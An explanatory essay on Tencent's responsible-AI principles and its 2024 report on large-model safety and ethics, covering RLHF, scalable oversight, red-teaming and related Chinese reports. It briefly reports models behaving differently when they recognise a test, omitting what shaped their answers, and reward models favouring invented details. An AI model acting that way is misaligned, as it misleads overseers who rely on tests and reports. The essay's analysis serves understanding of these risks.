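Tencent now publishes five Responsible AI Principles. Like ARCC, they cover fairness, privacy and human benefit, but they are shorter and focus on how the company manages risk.

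| Subject | ARCC | Current principles |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Explain decisions that AI makes or assists | Explain what AI can do and where its limits lie |
| Complaints | Let people challenge decisions, and provide relief for harm | Not mentioned |
| Risk | Benefits should substantially outweigh controllable risks | Set "safety red lines", and detect and handle emergencies |
| Future AI | General AI and superintelligence must serve humanity | AI should always serve humanity; no separate rule for more powerful systems |
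| Wider rules | Self-regulation, regulations, criminal law and international law | Contribute to technical standards and work with industry |

ARCC mostly says what AI in general "should" be, whereas the newer text describes what Tencent does or has already set up. That ought to make the newer text easier to check, since whether a company has a system for handling emergencies is a matter of fact. But Tencent doesn't say in the principles where its red lines are or who decides that a product has crossed one.

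The weaker promise on explanations matters most to people like the stallholder. If Tencent supplied the loan software, it could satisfy the current principle with a general notice about the software's limitations, even if nobody told her why she had been refused. She would have to rely on Article 24 to get that explanation.

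## What does the 2024 report on the safety and ethics of large models say?

In January 2024 Tencent Research Institute and four partners published 《大模型安全与伦理研究报告2024：以负责任AI引领大模型创新》 (roughly, "Large model safety and ethics research report 2024: leading large-model innovation with responsible AI"). ARCC had set out what AI should be like, and the new report deals more with how to achieve it. The report calls for companies to protect their models from attackers and to train them to behave in line with human values.

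### The authors

ChinAI (2024), Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, lists the institute's partners as a school at Tsinghua University, a laboratory at Zhejiang University and two Tencent teams. One is Zhuque Lab, which works on security, and the other is the team behind Hunyuan. The Hunyuan team knows which protections are practical, but it also has a reason not to disclose any that failed.

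It is not clear who led the work. Ding's headlines credit the institute, but a 2025 article in a Chinese ethics journal cites Zhuque Lab as the first author, the institute second and the Hunyuan team third. If the report itself uses that order, security researchers may have led the project, and the institute's policy researchers may have written less of it than the headlines suggest.

None of these sources names an individual author. The best clue to Cao's involvement is how closely the report resembles his signed work. Cao and Xu Yanling's *医疗领域多模态AI模型的机遇、挑战与治理应对* (2024), an article on medical AI, defines value alignment in terms of human values, goals, preferences or ethical principles. The report's definition, as summarized in Anderson's *Tencent Report* (2024) on the trade site Blockchain.News, is almost the same. The methods overlap too. But the article came out in September, eight months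 after the report, so Cao could have borrowed from the report without having written any of it.

### Protecting the model

According to Anderson, the 2024 report recommends that developers protect a model's source code and the environment they build it in. It also recommends strengthening the client side, link layer, service layer and infrastructure before launch.

Suppose a hospital uses a large model to answer patients' questions through a mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat. The client side is the program on the patient's phone, and the link layer is its connection to the hospital. The service layer is the software that handles each question, and the infrastructure is the machines that software runs on. A weakness in any of these could expose patients' records, even if the model answers every question correctly. After launch, the hospital must also protect anything outsiders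 can reach, such as its web pages and the interfaces other software uses to access the model.

Most of this is good advice for any online service. For problems specific to language models, the report highlighted a list of ten critical vulnerabilities from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes free guidance on software security. The edition current in January 2024 included theft of the model and leaks of sensitive information. It also included overreliance, which can happen without an attacker, such as when a patient trusts an answer they should have checked.

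According to Anderson, the 2024 report still treats data security, privacy breaches and resistance to attack as real difficulties, and asks companies to share what works. Companies may hesitate, because a detailed account of a defence can help attackers as well as competitors.

The report also proposes modelling the overall risks of AI and building systematic ways to evaluate safety. The work of CAICT, the think tank that co-edited the 2017 book, has since shown how hard it is to keep such evaluation broad. As Ding notes in issue 343 of ChinAI, CAICT's safety benchmark of April 2024 covered topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The update for the first quarter of 2025 gave results only for hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Hallucination is easier to measure than a desire for power, and it matters a great deal in a hospital, but a model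 that rarely invents facts could still be dangerous in other ways.

### Safety or security?

Translators have not settled on one English word for *anquan* in the report's title. Ding used "Security" in the headline of *ChinAI #253* (2024) but "Safety" in the link to the same report. A week later, in *ChinAI #254* (2024), he used "Security" in both places. Anderson chose "Safety". Ding translated *anquan* in a similar 2025 CAICT title as "safety/security", which is clumsy but probably the most accurate.

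Translating the title as "security and ethics" or "safety and ethics" changes what an English reader expects. "Security and ethics" suggests a report mainly about hacking, in which value alignment seems to be part of the ethics discussion. With "safety and ethics", alignment seems to be the main subject and the advice on protecting servers seems like a digression. The Chinese title naturally covers both subjects.

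This ambiguity also affects what the report seems to recommend. Anderson writes that it calls for "safety evaluation systems". If the Chinese phrase uses *anquan*, as it very likely does, a translator could just as well have written "security evaluation systems". At the hospital, a security test would check whether an outsider can get at the records, while a safety test would check whether the model gives dangerous advice to an honest patient. The hospital needs both, because a model could pass one and fail the other.

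### How developers align a model

Anderson lists four groups of alignment methods in the report: reinforcement learning from human feedback, scalable oversight, intervention in the training data, and explainable AI. Cao and Xu discuss the same methods and their limits in the medical article, so it is a good guide to how Cao understood the methods that year.

The report also gives an example of what can go wrong. In autumn 2022, a model it calls Davinci 3 wrote up a conversation between a doctor and a patient. It recorded that the patient was severely underweight, with a body mass index of 14.8, although nobody in the conversation had mentioned the patient's weight.

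To train a model with human feedback, developers start with one that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on questions related to the values they want it to have. Trainers may then score single answers or say which of two they prefer.

In the usual version, developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a number. The gap between two numbers stands for how likely a trainer is to prefer one answer to the other:

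P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, trainers should prefer A about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it may drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. Then they collect new feedback and repeat the process.

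Cao and Xu credit this method with much of ChatGPT's success, but admit that it scales badly, depends on the trainers' personal preferences and cannot guarantee long-term alignment. The invented body mass index illustrates the first two problems. A trainer with no medical knowledge, comparing two versions of the note, might prefer the one with the figure because it looks more thorough. The reward model would then learn to score invented details higher. Doctors who had read the whole conversation would make better trainers, but their time is expensive and the method needs many judgments.

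**Scalable oversight** is a response to the shortage of human attention. Developers use AI to help people supervise AI, or have a model check its own work. In the hospital, a second model could compare each note with the conversation and flag the body mass index, so the doctor would have one line to check instead of a page. But two models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, and a doctor who gets used to the flags may stop reading the rest of the note.

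Cao and Xu treat Anthropic's constitutional AI as the main alternative to human feedback. The model uses written principles to grade and rewrite answers, and developers train it on the rewritten answers. Its grades largely replace those of human trainers. This saves labour and puts the intended values in writing, where outsiders can argue with them. But the developers still have to choose the principles, and the model can misapply them.

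**Training data.** Developers can also remove false text and add better medical writing before they train the model. Cao and Xu want medical data to represent patients of different ethnicities, sexes, ages and cultures, because a model trained mostly on one group may misdiagnose others.

Better data would help with that kind of bias, but much less with Davinci 3's error. Cao and Xu explain that a model keeps something closer to a compressed version of its training text than a copy, and generates plausible text from that. Even a model trained only on accurate medical records could therefore produce a plausible number for a patient nobody had weighed.

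Cao and Xu describe using large models to explain other large models, and prompting a model to set out its reasoning step by step. A doctor who asked where the 14.8 came from might discover that it had no source, but the model could invent the explanation too. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer may do more harm than the answer alone, because it gives the doctor a reason to stop checking.

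Cao and Xu also recommend red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model fail before release. They note that OpenAI hired more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 for problems including false information and harmful content. Red-teaming can find faults that remain after ordinary training, but it cannot prove that none are left.

### Whose values?

None of these methods determines which values a model should have. Cao and Xu write that people have not agreed on a single set of human values for AI, and that the choice may depend entirely on the researchers' own judgment. They propose review teams that include ethicists, sociologists, medical professionals and patient representatives, with members from several cultures.

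That would be an improvement, since patients may notice things that engineers do not. But it leaves open who decides when the team disagrees. If a patient with a terminal illness asks how long she has to live, some members may want the model to answer directly, and others may want it to leave the matter to her doctor or family. Both views rest on respectable values.

Wang now calls alignment a pseudo-concept, partly because of such conflicts, but had defended it two years earlier. Wang and Cao also draw opposite lessons from OpenAI. Cao and Xu praise the company for setting up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. They do not mention that in the same month it disbanded its Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to align AI far more capable than people. Wang begins with that team and treats its end as evidence that alignment is mostly for show.

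Wang's evidence that one company changed its priorities is a reason to distrust that company's promises, but it does not show that the work was impossible. Cao and Xu's evidence is no stronger, because having a committee does not show that the committee can stop a release.

They also disagree about the drawbacks of alignment. Cao and Xu believe alignment can balance safety with innovation. Wang cites a paper from Stanford and MIT in which models trained fully on human feedback did 8.3% to 14.7% worse than unaligned ones on certain difficult tasks, but gives no title, so readers cannot easily check it. The essay's English translator suggests that this loss of performance may be a particularly Chinese concern, because Chinese companies have less computing power to spare. Even if the figures are right, a hospital might accept a somewhat less capable model that invented fewer symptoms, though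 a company competing to top a benchmark might not.

### What has changed since early 2024

These methods are still in use, but the report describes them as they stood in early 2024. Developers have since added a lot of training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, so they depend less on human scores. Many models now also work as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, and a trainer who sees only the final result may miss a harmful step. Researchers have found that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes good red-teaming results weaker evidence of safety. They have also found that the reasoning a model writes down can leave out what influenced its answer.

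Hallucination has not gone away either. In the CAICT results that Ding describes in ChinAI, all fifteen models had hallucination rates above 10%.

For newer work on the choice of values, Ding recommends *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, by a team led by Noam Kolt and Nicholas Caputo. They propose designing AI systems to follow legal rules made by legitimate institutions. In the hospital, the model could start from the law on patient consent instead of the preferences of whoever trained it. This gives developers a less arbitrary starting point, but much of what a patient might ask isn't covered by law, and laws can be unjust.

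### How readers received the report

Ding covered the report in two consecutive issues of his newsletter in February 2024, the second on value alignment. Six years earlier, he had used the 2017 book to argue that discussion of AI safety in China was "emerging". By the time he wrote about CAICT's 2025 report, he considered Chinese scholars and policymakers "very plugged into developments in global AI governance".

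One of Ding's examples was that CAICT had cited the OWASP list, which he remembered from the Tencent report. He does not claim that CAICT got the list from Tencent, and there is no reason to assume it did. The list is public and well known among people who work on software security, so both groups could easily have found it themselves.

The CAICT document, written partly by people from the industry and public security ministries, lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of fast-improving models. Officials were therefore using the idea of value alignment by 2025, though they could have picked it up from many Chinese or foreign publications.

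At least one scholar also considered the report worth citing. The 2025 ethics article cites it alongside an international survey of alignment research and a talk by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on the values of language models. The 2017 book is not known to have received a similar citation.

### Two reports that do name Cao

Two months before the Tencent report, Cao took part in a much larger project, the World Internet Conference's *Developing Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It lists Jianfeng Cao, Mengyin Wang and Jun Yuan as Tencent's members of the working group. The group drew on more than 40 organisations, including Baidu, Huawei, IBM and the British Standards Institution, and all seven editors came from CAICT.

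The 2024 report sorts the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, into three groups. The first is technical, for which the English text uses "security and safety" together. It covers biased data, leaks, false information and the danger that a fault in one large model will spread to every product built on it. The second concerns people's relations with machines, including emotional dependence on chatbots and losing the habit of thinking for oneself. The third concerns society, including lost jobs and the energy used in training.

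The list of contributors proves that Cao took part, but not that he wrote any particular sentence, because the report had many contributors and a separate team of editors. He may have contributed to the second group, since he wrote about emotional dependence in his own chapter on alignment the following year. However, chatbots and loneliness were a common topic in 2023, and the philosophers and legal scholars in the working group could also have raised it.

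His role in the second report is clearer. In July 2026, two research centres at Fudan University in Shanghai published a study of ethics in an age of superintelligence. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026) lists Cao, by then at Shenzhen University, as one of nine expert advisers. The Chinese edition lists the advisers separately from the twelve writers, who were led by the philosopher Yang Qingfeng. Another adviser, Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had also belonged to the World Internet Conference group.

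The writers argue that superintelligence would undermine the assumptions behind existing theories of risk, and propose ethical contracts between people and intelligent robots. Software would watch for conflicts under these contracts, people would discuss those it could not resolve, and a committee would ensure that humans made the final decision.

This fits awkwardly with Cao's own writing. In the medical article, he and Xu say that the law should treat AI as an object, with the producer liable for defects and the user liable only when at fault. An object cannot normally make a contract. The Fudan writers mean ethical contracts, so the two positions do not strictly contradict each other, but if a robot broke such a contract, under Cao's approach the injured person would still claim against the manufacturer. His being listed as an adviser therefore doesn't prove that he agrees with the central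 proposal.

On the same day, Fudan released a companion volume about a formula that the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance attributes to Tencent Research Institute, "reassure the public and empower humanity". The volume treats reassurance as the minimum requirement for AI and empowerment as the direction for its development. To reassure people, an AI system must be interpretable, traceable and open to human intervention. For example, if a hospital's model recommended the wrong drug, a doctor should be able to understand the recommendation and overrule it, and an investigator should be able to find out later how the model produced it.

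The first two requirements resemble ARCC's requirements that AI be comprehensible and controllable. The report sets standards for empowerment at three levels: capability, value and spirit. It also warns that AI's influence on how people think has drawbacks as well as benefits, which is less reassuring than the slogan. The center's announcement does not connect Cao with the formula, and his years at the institute are not enough evidence that he wrote it.
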